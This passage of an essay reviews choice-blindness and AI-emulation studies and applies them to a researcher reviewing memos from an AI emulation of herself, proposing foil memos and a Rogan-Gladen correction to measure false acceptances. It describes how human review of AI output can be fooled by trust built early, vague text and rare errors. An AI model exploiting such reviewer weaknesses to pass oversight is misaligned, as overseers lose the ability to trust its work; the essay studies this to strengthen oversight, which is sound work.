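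Another Lund experiment, which Pärnamets also describes, tested whether pairs notice more swaps than individuals. Forty individuals and 36 pairs chose which of two strangers would make the better flatmate, and were sometimes shown the one they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Individuals detected 20% of the swaps and pairs detected 35%. If each member of a pair had an independent 20% chance of noticing and always spoke up, the pair would detect about 36%. Discussion therefore does not seem to have made people more alert or more inclined to avoid disagreement.

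### Forgetting the original choice

The simplest explanation for people failing to notice a switch is that they have forgotten their choice. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, tested this with 88 people, who rated how sympathetic they found each of 20 women's faces on a scale from 1 to 10. Two seconds after each rating, they saw the face again with a score presented as theirs and, for ten of the faces, typed their reasons. For three of those ten, the score was three points away from the one they had given.

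Participants commented on the change in 107 of the 264 swap trials (40.5%), so they missed about 59%. (The paper's abstract gives 41% as the share they missed, but according to the counts in its results, that is the share they commented on.) They then filled in some questionnaires, learned that the researchers had altered some scores, and tried to recall their original ratings for the ten faces.

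When people tried to recall their original scores, they gave the altered score in only 2.7% of cases and exactly the original in 46.6%, which was no worse than for scores that nobody had altered (45.8%). If answers within one point also count as matches, 84.5% matched the original score and 9.5% the altered one. People recalled the original in 42.7% of cases after missing a swap and 52.3% after catching one, a gap small enough to be chance.

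The participants may have been rating the faces afresh rather than remembering their first ratings, though, and Sagana and colleagues could not tell which they were doing. A new rating of the same face will often fall within a point of the first. The altered scores did have some influence, because the recalled ratings for those faces differed from the originals by about half a point on average, in the direction of the false score, compared with about a quarter of a point when the scores were unaltered.

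On either reading, most people could give something close to their original answer when asked, though they had not done so minutes earlier with the wrong number in front of them. The difference may lie in the task, since recalling a score requires people to check it and explaining one doesn't.

An interview study by Claire Petitmengin and colleagues also suggests that people can miss a swap while still having the information they need to detect it. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in that study detected 80% of swaps after an interview that helped them describe how they made their choice, and 33% without one. Forgetting still matters after a long delay, as the studies of witnesses and of people's past misdeeds suggest.

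A person may endorse a memo that contradicts her own view because reading the memo does not require her to recall that view.

### Deciding whose mistake it is

When something looks wrong, a participant can doubt either the experimenter or their own memory. Marchant and colleagues varied how reliable the experimenter seemed. In their first experiment, 77 students chose between pairs of faces on a computer, and on trials 7, 10 and 14 their choice was swapped for the other face. After each choice they clicked a button to give a reason, and one button read "I chose the other card". After trial 8, participants in two of the three groups saw a fake Windows error message and had to fetch help. An actor playing a researcher then either fixed the problem confidently or admitted to lacking the skills. The third group saw no error.

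In the second experiment, with 41 students, the same actor pretended to be another participant in the waiting room and talked about the laboratory's good or bad reputation.

| Swap | Seemed competent | No cue | Seemed incompetent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, before the error message | 15% | 13% | 11% |
| First experiment, next swap after it | 11% | 13% | 44% |
| First experiment, last swap | 15% | 29% | 30% |
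| Second experiment, first swap | 0% | no such group | 25% |
| Second experiment, second swap | 10% | no such group | 20% |
| Second experiment, third swap | 14% | no such group | 15% |

Participants objected much more often just after they had reason to doubt the researchers, but the effect faded within a few trials. The groups were small, and the 25% in the second experiment was five people. A third experiment, with 442 people online, used only a welcome message that made the research team sound either more or less experienced. As before, people who read the less impressive message objected more often, and only at the first swap.

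Marchant and colleagues explain these results with a threshold. A swap gives a person a noisy sense that something is wrong, and they object only if that sense is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how likely they think an error is and on what they would lose by speaking up.

Whether people object can depend heavily on how often they expect swaps to happen. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a certain feeling of wrongness is 50 times as likely after a real swap as after a lapse of one's own memory. That feeling should raise your estimate that a swap has just happened to about 72% if you think swaps happen once in 20 trials, but to only about 5% if you think they happen once in 1,000. In the second case, you could notice the mismatch, reasonably blame your own memory, and accept the wrong face.

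A lower threshold for objecting should also produce more false alarms. The first experiment showed no difference between the groups. In the second, people who had heard bad things about the laboratory rejected 2.9% of their own real choices, compared with 0.4% in the other group. In the third, the rates were 3.9% and 2.4%. Some of the extra objections may reflect a general readiness to complain, but in the second experiment false alarms rose far less than correct objections to the first swap.

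Participants who saw a competent researcher were no less likely to object than those who saw no researcher. Marchant and colleagues infer that people assume from the start that experimenters do not make mistakes. A person reviewing an emulation of herself may begin with more doubt, but the developers could easily remove it. If they tell Ana that her emulation agreed with her on 97% of test questions, she has good reason to conclude that an odd step in its memo is something she once thought and has forgotten.

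### Warning people in advance

If people miss swaps because they don't expect any, a warning should help. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018) showed 119 people four films of minor crimes and asked them to pick each culprit out of six photographs or say the culprit was not there. Two days later, participants explained their decisions as if to a judge. In two of the four cases, the photograph they were shown was of someone they had not picked.

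One group first read a warning that procedural errors can occur when eyewitnesses identify someone. Two other groups read a warning only after giving their explanations, and one of these warnings described how someone other than the person they had identified could end up on trial. A fourth group received no warning. Everyone then completed a questionnaire that asked whether they had noticed anything strange, told them that some participants had seen wrong faces, and asked them to name any swaps.

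Across the four groups, participants objected at once to 18.9% of the swaps and had identified 60.9% by the end. The group that read the warning first objected sooner than the two groups that read one later. It also objected sooner than the group without a warning, but that difference could have been chance, and its total by the end was no higher than theirs. Sagana and colleagues concluded that a warning helps people detect swaps sooner but doesn't help them detect more.

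That conclusion may understate the effect of warnings. When participants were explaining their decisions, only one group had read a warning, so the other three can form a single comparison group. The odds ratios in the paper imply that the warned group immediately objected to about 30% of the swaps and the other three to about 15%. The final totals are a poor test of the warning, because by then everyone had read about the wrong faces in the questionnaire. Sagana and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire was a stronger warning than any of theirs.

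The first figure, for immediate objections, is the relevant one for a reviewer like Ana, because nobody tells her after she signs that some memos were wrong and asks her which. A warning that doubled her immediate objections would be useful even if she still missed most of the mismatches.

Participants' confidence in their identifications fell from 69% to 44% when they saw the wrong person, but only from 71% to 66% when they saw the right one. Even if the confidence of everyone who objected at once had dropped from 69% to zero, the average would have fallen by only about 13 points. Others must have grown less sure without saying that anything was wrong, as people did in the Argentine political survey. A yes-or-no review would not record this loss of confidence.

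### Changing one's mind

A participant shown the face they did not choose may decide that it is fine. Lisa Bortolotti and Ema Sullivan-Bissett discuss this possibility in a 2021 paper, *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?* As Grassi and colleagues describe their view, many participants have changed their choice without realising it, so it would be wrong to say that these participants cannot see into their own minds.

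Grassi and colleagues agree that people change their minds, but think people usually know when they have done so. In both of their experiments, people were more likely to object to a swap when they had felt confident in their choice, but confidence had little or no connection with which swaps they identified afterwards. So participants who had been unsure seem to have noticed about as many swaps as the others but objected to fewer. While explaining their choices, one described a choice as "a 50:50 decision", and others said the two pictures were so similar that they had just picked one.

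If accepting a swap meant changing one's mind, people's later choices should follow the swap. The evidence is uneven. The political surveys found clear shifts, some lasting a week. But when Vogel and colleagues had participants choose again between the same faces, those who had accepted an ordinary swap returned to their original choice almost as often as those who had rejected one, and the difference could easily be chance. The sympathy ratings also changed little, although Sagana and colleagues had asked participants to recall their first rating rather than give their current one.

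A change of mind is most plausible as an explanation when the two options are close. It is less plausible when someone accepts a move from one end of a moral scale to the other, unless they never had much of an opinion. An emulation's memo will usually be close to what the original thinks, so this explanation may matter more in a review than in many of the experiments. Ana might notice that the memo ranks two risks in the opposite order from hers, decide that either order would do, and sign. This is reasonable each time, but over hundreds of memos it would let the emulation settle every question on which she is nearly indifferent.

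### Knowing the material

A researcher reviewing work in their own field knows the material far better than a student looking at strangers' faces. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people's knowledge of what they were judging varied, not from professionals checking work under their own name. Grassi and colleagues almost abolished choice blindness by replacing faces with colour photographs of varied scenes, if later identifications are counted as detections. They expect it to be weak or absent with familiar faces. Money made no clear difference in their first experiment. About half the participants believed that correct answers would improve their chances in a prize draw, but they objected no more often than the rest, though both groups were already highly motivated.

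In the study of warnings, the odds of catching a swap were about 2.4 times as high for witnesses who had identified the right person as for those who had been wrong. The accurate witnesses presumably remembered the culprit better and could compare the photograph with their memory of the film as well as with their earlier answer. This advantage is not certain, because earlier work by the same group gave inconsistent results, including one study in which accurate witnesses did worse.

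The kind of change seems to matter more. In another study by Sagana and colleagues, witnesses missed 71% to 82% of swaps when the researchers replaced one identified face with another. Witnesses who had said that the culprit was not in the line-up, and later saw a photograph of the person they had supposedly identified, missed only 12% to 18%. The study of warnings found a smaller difference in the same direction. Similarly, people who had said that they never did something, such as stealing a bike, were better at noticing that their answer had become "three times" than people whose answer had changed from "three times" to "six times".

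To notice a switch, someone who picked a face from a line-up has to remember which one, while someone who rejected the whole line-up only has to notice that there is a face at all. A person credited with an answer to a question she has always called unanswerable would probably notice just as easily.

Expertise could help by turning small differences into differences of kind. Two proposals for training honest models may look alike to an outsider, while a specialist puts them in different camps because one relies on human judgement at a step where the other doesn't. This is a plausible guess, not an experimental result. Expertise would protect Ana best on distinctions her field has already named, but an emulation doing new work would often depart from her on distinctions nobody has drawn yet.

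### What a signature leaves out

In the first experiment by Grassi and colleagues, participants accepted 143 of the 328 swapped pictures, but they gave some sign of noticing, then or later, in all but 23 of those cases. Counting acceptances alone would therefore greatly underestimate how well people know their own choices. It would still correctly measure how often a signature misleads the people who rely on it, because a reviewer who notices a mismatch in a memo and signs anyway has endorsed it just as firmly as one who sees nothing wrong.

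People reviewing an emulation would have reasons for keeping quiet much like the participants'. Many participants thought the wrong pictures were part of the procedure. Ana knows that an emulation is an approximation, so unless somebody has told her how much difference is too much, she may take small departures from her views as normal. She would then be reading her instructions fairly when she kept quiet, but colleagues who read them more strictly would misunderstand her signature.

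If she missed a mismatch because she never recalled her own view, she signed sincerely but without drawing on what she knows. She might have given a colleague the opposite answer the day before. If she blamed the mismatch on her own poor memory, her signature partly reflects what the developers told her about the emulation. They could then cite her high acceptance rate as proof that the emulation is faithful, even though their assurances helped produce that rate.

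If Ana has changed her mind, she could probably report it, since participants often seemed aware that they were settling for the other option. But a form with only "yes" and "no" gives her no way to do so.

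## People judging machine imitations of themselves

Ana knows that a machine wrote the memo she reviews. In that respect, her situation is closer to studies that don't deceive participants, in which people knowingly read an AI system's account of what they think. Most of these studies measure how much people like the imitation. But accepting an accurate imitation is not a mistake, so a study can count false acceptances only if participants gave their own answers independently and then judged the machine's answers one at a time.

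### Answers that Dennett would have signed

In an early case from 2022, Eric Schwitzgebel, Anna Strasser and Matthew Crosby trained GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, on millions of words by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. According to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, they asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, put the same questions to the model, and collected four of its answers to each. Strasser said one advantage of choosing a living philosopher was that they could ask him what he thought of the results.

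The team then showed people all five answers to each question and asked which was Dennett's. The 25 experts on his work averaged 5.1 right out of ten. Random guessing would average two, and the team had expected at least eight. On two of the questions, the experts picked one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

The experts had the most trouble picking out Dennett's answer to the question of whether humans could ever build a robot that has beliefs and desires. One answer said that some existing robots already have them. Another said that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they can't act on them. Dennett gave one of these opposing answers and the model gave the other, so answers that sound like Dennett can evidently reach very different conclusions.

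Dennett thought most of the machine's answers were pretty good, but a few were nonsense or got his views wrong. He said a few of the best "say something I would sign on to without further ado".

Dennett may have been right to sign the machine answers, since a model trained on his published views will often repeat those views. His own answers to the ten questions already existed, so a comparison could have shown whether the machine answers he would sign agreed with them, which a general impression can't do. The experts knew his work well and still had difficulty telling his answers from the machine's. They were judging authorship, not whether Dennett would agree, but their difficulty suggests that a lab may not be able to rely on colleagues to catch what the person being imitated misses.

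### An AI system's account of a person's values

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, did collect independent answers. Twenty people chatted with an AI companion called Day for about a month and also filled in a 57-question survey of their values. Each question described a person, such as one who finds it important that their country is secure and stable, and participants rated how much they resembled that person from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). An AI model then answered the same survey for each participant, using only their chats. On average, its answers matched the participant's exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Random answers from both would give about 17% and 44%.

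Participants later compared two charts of their values, one based on their own answers and one on the model's, without knowing which was which. Fifteen thought their own chart represented them better, and five preferred the model's. Some of the five had good reasons. One had misread several survey questions, and another thought she had chosen the middle of the scale out of habit, which she believed was common among Korean respondents. People's own survey answers can misrepresent them, so choosing the model's version sometimes corrects an error.

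Participants also went through the survey question by question, on a page that showed the model's score next to their own, with the model's reasoning written in the first person as if the participant were speaking. One man had given the question about national security a 5, and the model had given it a 2 because the subject had never come up in his chats. He seemed to accept this: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

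He must have noticed the difference, because both numbers were on the screen. He seems to have given up an opinion he had recorded because the explanation was fluent, which Yun and colleagues call a clear example of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. A woman who had given caring for nature a 5 found the model's 2 fair because she does little to help, although the question was about what matters to her.

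Other participants kept their own answers. One woman had described herself in the chats as embarrassed to exist, so the model gave her a 6 for wanting to avoid being shamed. She kept her 3, saying she doesn't really care what other people think of her. One man rejected a 5 for wanting power over people, although the model's reasoning sounded like something he would have typed. Another laughed when the model treated his cheap kebab lunch as evidence about how much he cared about wealth. Yun and colleagues describe these cases individually and don't count them, so their study shows that people sometimes accept an answer that contradicts their own, but not how often.

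In another part of the interview, participants used the same six-point scale to rate answers to five questions. For each question, they saw four answers from different AI personas, again without labels. They had written three of the questions themselves, as things they would ask a potential friend.

| Persona behind the answer | Question about wealth | Question about community and freedom | Participant's own questions |
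|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, based on the chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The participant, based on the survey | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Someone with random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The participant's opposite | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

People could usually pick out the answer from the opposite persona, but they rated it higher on the two general questions than on their own questions. Two participants gave high ratings both to an answer modelled on them and to its opposite, and one said the two didn't contradict each other. He may have been right, since a view about wealth has several sides and the opposite persona was only the model's prediction of what he would reject. Many questions in alignment theory are at least as broad as the one about wealth, so a researcher might endorse two memos whose writers meant them to conflict.

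The ratings also combine an answer's content with its style. Participants commented on style more than on anything else, and some said they believed an answer but would never put it that way. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on machines that impersonate specific people, describes an earlier test in which training a model further on someone's messages captured their chat style better, while letting a model look up stored information about them captured their opinions and preferences better. The emulation that sounds most like Ana may therefore not be the one that agrees with her most.

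### Twins that answer surveys

Researchers use the term "digital twin" for an AI system that answers as a particular person would. Chan, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, made twins of 88 paid online survey takers. Each person answered 25 questions about their background and three surveys on topics such as crime and immigration. OpenAI's GPT-4o then predicted their answers to 43 more questions. The twin filled in an answer for the person when the model assigned it a probability above 75%, which happened for about half the questions.

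Participants then answered those questions themselves, and saw each of the twin's answers only after giving their own. The twin's answers differed from theirs by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about 2.3 for two people answering at random. Overall, 61% of participants said the twin's answers often matched their choices and another 32% said they sometimes did, but only 6% trusted it fully.

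These verdicts seem reasonable, and the participants could hardly have gone wrong, because they had just given their own answers. The study doesn't show what they would have accepted if they had seen the twin's answers first. Chan and colleagues point out that a working version would skip the step in which people answer for themselves, since the twin is meant to save them the trouble. An emulated researcher would also be used without the real researcher answering first.

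*CogniPair* (2025) reports two smaller studies. In the first, twenty people watched recordings of their twins on simulated speed dates. They rated the fidelity of the twins' behavior 5.6 out of 7 and agreed with 74% of the twins' choices when they faced the same scenarios. In the second, ten other people watched their twins in job interviews, rated their fidelity 5.8, and agreed with 81% of their choices. So people can find an imitation lifelike and still reject about a fifth to a quarter of its decisions. The agreement figures measure accuracy only if participants chose before they saw what the twin chose. If they watched first, some may have agreed because the twin had persuaded them.

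Stricter comparisons have found a weaker match between people and their machine twins. *Who are you?* cites a study that built each twin from more than 500 of a person's survey answers. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' answers had a correlation of only 0.20 with the person's own, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The twins did only modestly better than a language model that knew nothing about the individual.

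A twin can have both a low correlation and a small average error. Most people's answers to most survey questions are fairly near the average, so a twin that always gave the average answer would rarely be far off, but it would miss everything that distinguishes one person from another. An emulation of Ana could similarly do well by writing what most alignment researchers think, because she and her colleagues would agree with most of it.

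Any count of false acceptances also has to allow for people disagreeing with themselves. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of personalities, notes that participants in one study reproduced their own answers only imperfectly two weeks later, and argues that this limits how closely any copy can match them. If Ana would reach the same conclusion 85% of the time when asked a question twice, even a perfect emulation would contradict her recorded answer on about 15% of questions. If she accepted the memos on those questions, a strict comparison with her notes would count them all as false acceptances.

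### Running a replica of oneself

A few people have built replicas of themselves and described using them. One commenter under *Why there is still one instance of Eliezer Yudkowsky* used Gemini 2.5, a Google model from 2025. A script split 8 megabytes of text into pieces small enough for the model to read and combined the results into one answer. After many experiments, the commenter found the answers surprisingly good at times and thought Gemini 2.5 was the first model that could sometimes think like a particular person as well as copy their style. The replica criticised ideas, moderated a research group's chat, and helped design the software it was running on. The commenter did not expect brilliant insights from replicas in 2025. Another commenter was more doubtful and argued that models trained to talk like someone still make things up, get distracted and fail to learn from experience.

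The favourable account is a self-report by a commenter who used the replica and judged its answers. The commenter does not describe writing down their own answers in advance for comparison. They saw their own thinking in the replica's answers, but the account does not show whether they recognised it accurately or accepted the answers too easily.

A replica is harder to judge when it helps design its own software. An owner who adopts its suggestions becomes more like it, so the two will agree more often even if the replica never improves. If Ana works with her replica for a year and the share of its suggestions she accepts rises from 80% to 95%, either of them may have learned to think like the other.

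In *Sideloading*, Alexey Turchin tried to measure the quality of a replica built by giving a language model a very long prompt about a person. The measures include factual accuracy about the person's life and "vibe", or how well the replica captures their style. Turchin's preliminary estimates for a replica of Turchin were around 70% for facts, 20% for vibe and almost nothing for new insights. These scores are low, so building a replica does not make its owner uncritical of it. The score for facts is the easiest to trust because the owner can look up a date or a place, while the score for style depends on somebody's judgement.

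### Forgetting whose idea it was

*The AI Memory Gap* also reports an experiment that tested how well 184 people remembered which ideas had come from an AI system. Each person wrote down 40 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, thinking of half themselves and copying the other half from a chatbot. They then wrote a sentence about each idea, with the chatbot's help for half of them. About six days later, they saw the sentences again and said where each idea and its wording had come from.

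Participants identified the source of an idea correctly 92% of the time when both the idea and the sentence were their own, and 79% of the time when the chatbot had supplied both. When the idea came from the chatbot but they had written the sentence themselves, they were right only 38% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. So they claimed the chatbot's idea as their own in most of these cases. Their confidence about such ideas averaged 80 out of 100 and was barely higher when they were right than when they were wrong.

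The psychologists Louisa-Jayne Stark and Timothy Perfect had found something similar without any AI. In their experiments, people suggested unusual uses for everyday objects and then thought of ways to improve one another's suggestions. A week later, they were more likely to recall someone else's idea as their own if they had tried to improve it. Imagining the idea did not have this effect. Putting effort into an idea seems to leave a memory much like that of having thought of it.

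A careful reviewer would be especially prone to this mistake. Suppose Ana likes a point in her emulation's memo and rewrites it in her own words for a talk. When a later memo repeats the point, she may remember reaching that conclusion herself, and so have no reason to doubt that the emulation reasons as she does.

The experiment also included 20 sentences that participants had never seen. They said they remembered working on 18% of those about unfamiliar problems and 39% of those about problems they had worked on. The sentences about familiar problems were meant to be easy to reject, since each contained an invented name. One proposed using "AquaClean" kelp, genetically modified to collect microplastics. Two-thirds of all the sentences were the participants' own, so yes was a sensible guess for anyone unsure, but that can't explain why people claimed sentences on familiar problems about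 twice as often.

These experiments measure whether people remember who came up with an idea. They can't show how often people endorse a view they would not have reached, because a participant who forgot that the chatbot suggested an idea may have agreed with it all along. The participants also had little stake in the ideas, and fewer than one in ten guessed beforehand that the second session would test their memory of them. A conclusion that Ana spent months on should be much harder to confuse with somebody else's than a three-word idea about plastic.

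### Descriptions that fit anyone

People can also accept an imitation of themselves because it is vague. In 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer showed that people rate general statements about personality as highly accurate when they believe the statements were written specifically for them. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes later studies that confirmed this effect, known as the Forer or Barnum effect. People found favourable descriptions truer than unfavourable ones, and thought that whoever wrote them was more skilled. The effect may be weaker in other settings, such as when people judge the quality of recommendation systems.

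*Divination by Prompt* (2026) applies the idea to people on Chinese social media who ask DeepSeek to tell their fortunes. Many of those who took a clear position called the chatbot highly accurate, sometimes "scarily" so. The paper attributes this largely to the Forer effect and people's tendency to notice what confirms their expectations. But people are more likely to post about a striking success than a dull failure, so the posts are poor evidence of how often users were impressed.

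Forer's method has an advantage over these posts because it can show that acceptance is uninformative without a record of what each person thinks. If a description fits nearly everyone, a person's agreement with it doesn't show that its writer knew anything about them in particular. The persona with random values in the study by Yun and colleagues worked in much the same way. It received middling ratings, between 3.35 and 3.70, partly because some participants found its answers nice or general enough to cover any kind of value. A rating of 3 meant "a little like me", so on average participants saw some resemblance to themselves in a persona that wasn't based on them.

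Language models may be prone to writing text of this kind. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes a study in which people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among people who relied heavily on AI than among those who wrote without it. The paper concludes that the AI-written essays fail to convey what their users think. Because the study compares groups, it can't show what any one person would have argued alone, but it suggests that people will hand in a neutral essay when they might have taken a side themselves.

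An emulation with the same habit might write a memo saying that private notes could help a model reason but could also help it hide things, and that labs should weigh the benefit against the risk carefully. Ana would have firmly opposed private notes, so the memo does not match her conclusion, even though she would not dispute any sentence in it.

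## A review that measures its own false acceptances

Depending on the experiment, participants missed anywhere from under a tenth to about nine-tenths of the swaps. That range is too wide for a lab to predict how often Ana would endorse a memo that doesn't match her view, and her task differs from the participants' tasks in ways that could raise or lower the rate. But the lab can measure her rate by mixing foils, which are memos it knows don't match her view, into each batch she reviews. Each foil she accepts is a false acceptance.

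### How the review differs from the experiments

Ana should be harder to fool than participants who thought the choice was theirs, because she knows that a machine wrote the memo. But people can trust a machine as readily as they trust an experimenter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product look credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. An emulation could also earn trust by being right at first.

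On a new problem she has no earlier answer to compare with the memo, so she will probably miss more mismatches than the participants did. This may matter less than it seems, because many people who missed a swap had the information they needed to notice it and didn't use it.

Higher stakes did little to help shoppers or pupils catch swaps, so they probably won't help Ana much either. If her team spent a year building the emulation, her stake in its success could even make her more willing to accept its work.

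Her expertise and the time she can spend should help most, though experts miss a lot too. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a test in which a journal sent 607 of its reviewers three published trials with nine major errors added. The reviewers found 2.6 of them on average. In a trial that NEJM Clinician summarised, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases with access to ChatGPT. Those given advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those given error-free advice. These studies tested whether experts could tell if work was correct. Ana's question is easier in one respect, because she is the best authority on her own views, but on a new problem she has to form her view while reading someone else's.

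Mismatches may also be rarer in a review than in the experiments. In the first face experiment, three of the fifteen choices were swapped, whereas a useful emulation might go wrong less often. People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of this among radiologists and airport security staff. The evidence comes from searching images, but a reader who has approved 50 memos in a row may well read the next one less carefully.

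Only some of these differences favour Ana, and nobody knows how large most of them are. The lab therefore has to measure how often she accepts foils to work out how far it can trust her acceptances.

### From acceptances to matches

Suppose the emulation writes a batch of memos and a share *p* of them match Ana's view. The lab wants to know *p* but can observe only *a*, the share she accepts. Let *g* be the share she accepts among memos the lab knows match her view, and *f* the share of foils she accepts.

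Ana accepts a share *g* of the matching memos and a share *f* of the rest, so

*a* = *pg* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Subtracting *f* from both sides gives *a* − *f* = *p*(*g* − *f*), and therefore

*p* = (*a* − *f*) / (*g* − *f*)

If the emulation never matched her view, she would accept its memos as often as foils, and *a* would equal *f*. If it always matched, *a* would equal *g*. The formula measures how far *a* is along the way from *f* to *g*.

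Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978), which pointed out that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease. In screening terms, *g* is the test's sensitivity (how often it detects the disease when present) and 1 − *f* is its specificity (how often it clears a healthy person).

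*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. In a separate study, the same type of test detected 94% of infections but also gave a positive result for one of 32 uninfected people. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is roughly how far chance alone would typically throw it off. Most of this uncertainty comes from using only 32 uninfected people to estimate how often the test gives a false positive. Foils serve the same purpose in a review as those uninfected people, so a lab that uses very few foils will have the same problem.

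Suppose Ana reviews 100 memos and accepts 90, *g* is 0.95, and the lab has measured *f* with 40 foils. The table shows how to interpret her 90 acceptances for different values of *f*.

| Share of foils accepted (*f*) | Estimated share of memos that match (*p*) | False acceptances among the 90 | Standard error of *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 6 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 14 | 0.13 |
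| 0.8 | 0.67 | 27 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 90 | more than 1 |

A 90% acceptance rate can come from an excellent emulation or a useless one. The middle rows are plausible, because people on the Argentine political website let stand 55% of the answers that Rieznik and colleagues had altered and about 93% of the unaltered ones.

The standard errors come from a formula in the paper by Edwards and colleagues. If Ana reviews *n* memos and *k* foils, and the lab knows *g* exactly, the standard error is

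√[ *a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*k* ] / (*g* − *f*)

When *f* is 0.8, the square root is 0.037, and dividing it by 0.15 gives 0.24. When *f* is 0.5, the square root is 0.031, and dividing it by 0.45 gives 0.07. The square roots are nearly the same, so almost all of the difference between 0.24 and 0.07 comes from the gap between *g* and *f*. If the gap is zero, Ana's acceptances carry no information about the emulation, however many memos she reads.

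The formula can also estimate a negative share of matches, as it would if Ana accepted 90% of the emulation's memos but 93% of the foils. This can happen by chance in small samples, or because the foils were more convincing than the emulation's own work.

### Fewer false acceptances or a longer review

A lab that finds *f* = 0.8 would gain little by having Ana review more memos. Even with unlimited memos, the standard error would still be 0.14, because 40 foils give only a rough estimate of *f*.

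Suppose the lab instead improves the review so that Ana accepts only half of the foils. If two-thirds of the emulation's memos match her view, her overall acceptance rate falls from 90% to 80%, and the standard error falls from 0.24 to 0.11. With *f* still at 0.8, the lab would need about 530 memos and 210 foils, more than five times as many, to reach the same precision. Lowering *f* also prevents false acceptances, while lengthening the review only makes the estimate of them more accurate.

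Instead of using the formula, Ana could reach her own conclusions on 40 randomly chosen problems and have someone compare them with the emulation's. The standard error would be about 0.05 if 89% matched and 0.07 if two-thirds did. Both are smaller than the errors from the review with foils, but this method takes far more of her time. Suppose she needs half an hour to review a memo and two days to reach her own conclusion. The 140 reviews would take about nine working days, enough time to reach only four conclusions. Comparing those four would give a standard error of about 0.16 in the first case and 0.24 in the second. So the review is well worth doing if she accepts half the foils, but if she accepts 80% of them, she would learn about as much by working on four problems herself.

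Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, make a similar comparison for AI systems that grade other systems' answers. They tested seven AI judges on a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot replies. With all seven judges, a large number of corrected AI judgments gave a result no more precise than using the same human effort to grade answers directly. The researchers expect that to change as judges improve.

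So far the example has treated *g* as known. If the lab estimates it from 40 memos that match Ana's view, the standard errors rise from 0.07 to 0.10 and from 0.24 to 0.29. The lab then has to divide its effort between foils and known matches, and Lee and colleagues show that an equal split is often wasteful. They suggest starting with about ten items of each kind and using the results to set the proportions. For Ana, the best split would be about 3.5 known matches for every foil if *f* is 0.5, and nearly equal numbers if *f* is 0.8.

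The calculation also assumes that each memo is independent evidence, which is false if ten memos from the same project share one wrong assumption. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) addresses a similar problem when it uses the correction to estimate how often different reviewers' comments are alike. It estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole papers, so that comments on the same paper stay together. A lab could resample Ana's projects in the same way.

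Finally, the lab has to decide in advance what counts as a match. A memo that reaches Ana's conclusion through an argument she rejects could reasonably count either way. If the foils follow one definition and Ana follows another, *f* will reflect that difference as well as her mistakes.

### Making foils as plausible as the emulation's mistakes

The correction works only if Ana accepts foils about as often as she accepts the emulation's real mismatches. Foils that are too easy to spot make the emulation look better than it is. Suppose she accepts 80% of the real mismatches but only 50% of the foils. If she accepts 90% of the emulation's memos overall, the lab would calculate that 89% of them match when the true figure is 67%.

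Airports already have this problem. Many countries require them to project fake threats, such as guns and bombs, into X-ray images of real luggage and to record how many the security staff find. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of these images. The screeners found 34% unrealistic, either because the object was in an odd position, or because no terrorist would have hidden it there. One such image showed a gun on top of a small purse. Staff at the airport studied caught 88% of the fake threats, but Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates the share of real ones they would catch.

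Screeners rated 65% of the fake images unrealistic when the threat lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was in a bag. Foils for Ana should likewise appear inside a full memo, surrounded by claims she agrees with and written in the emulation's usual style. A one-paragraph summary of a view she opposes would be too easy to recognize as a fake.

The simplest way to make a foil is to reverse the conclusion. The lab picks a question on which Ana has written down her view but not published it, and has the emulation argue the opposite. The lab can then easily be sure that the memo doesn't match her view. In the Swedish moral survey, people accepted about half of reversed opinions, but that survey used single statements on general topics. A researcher reading a whole memo in her own field will probably catch most reversals, as did many people who understood the logic problems.

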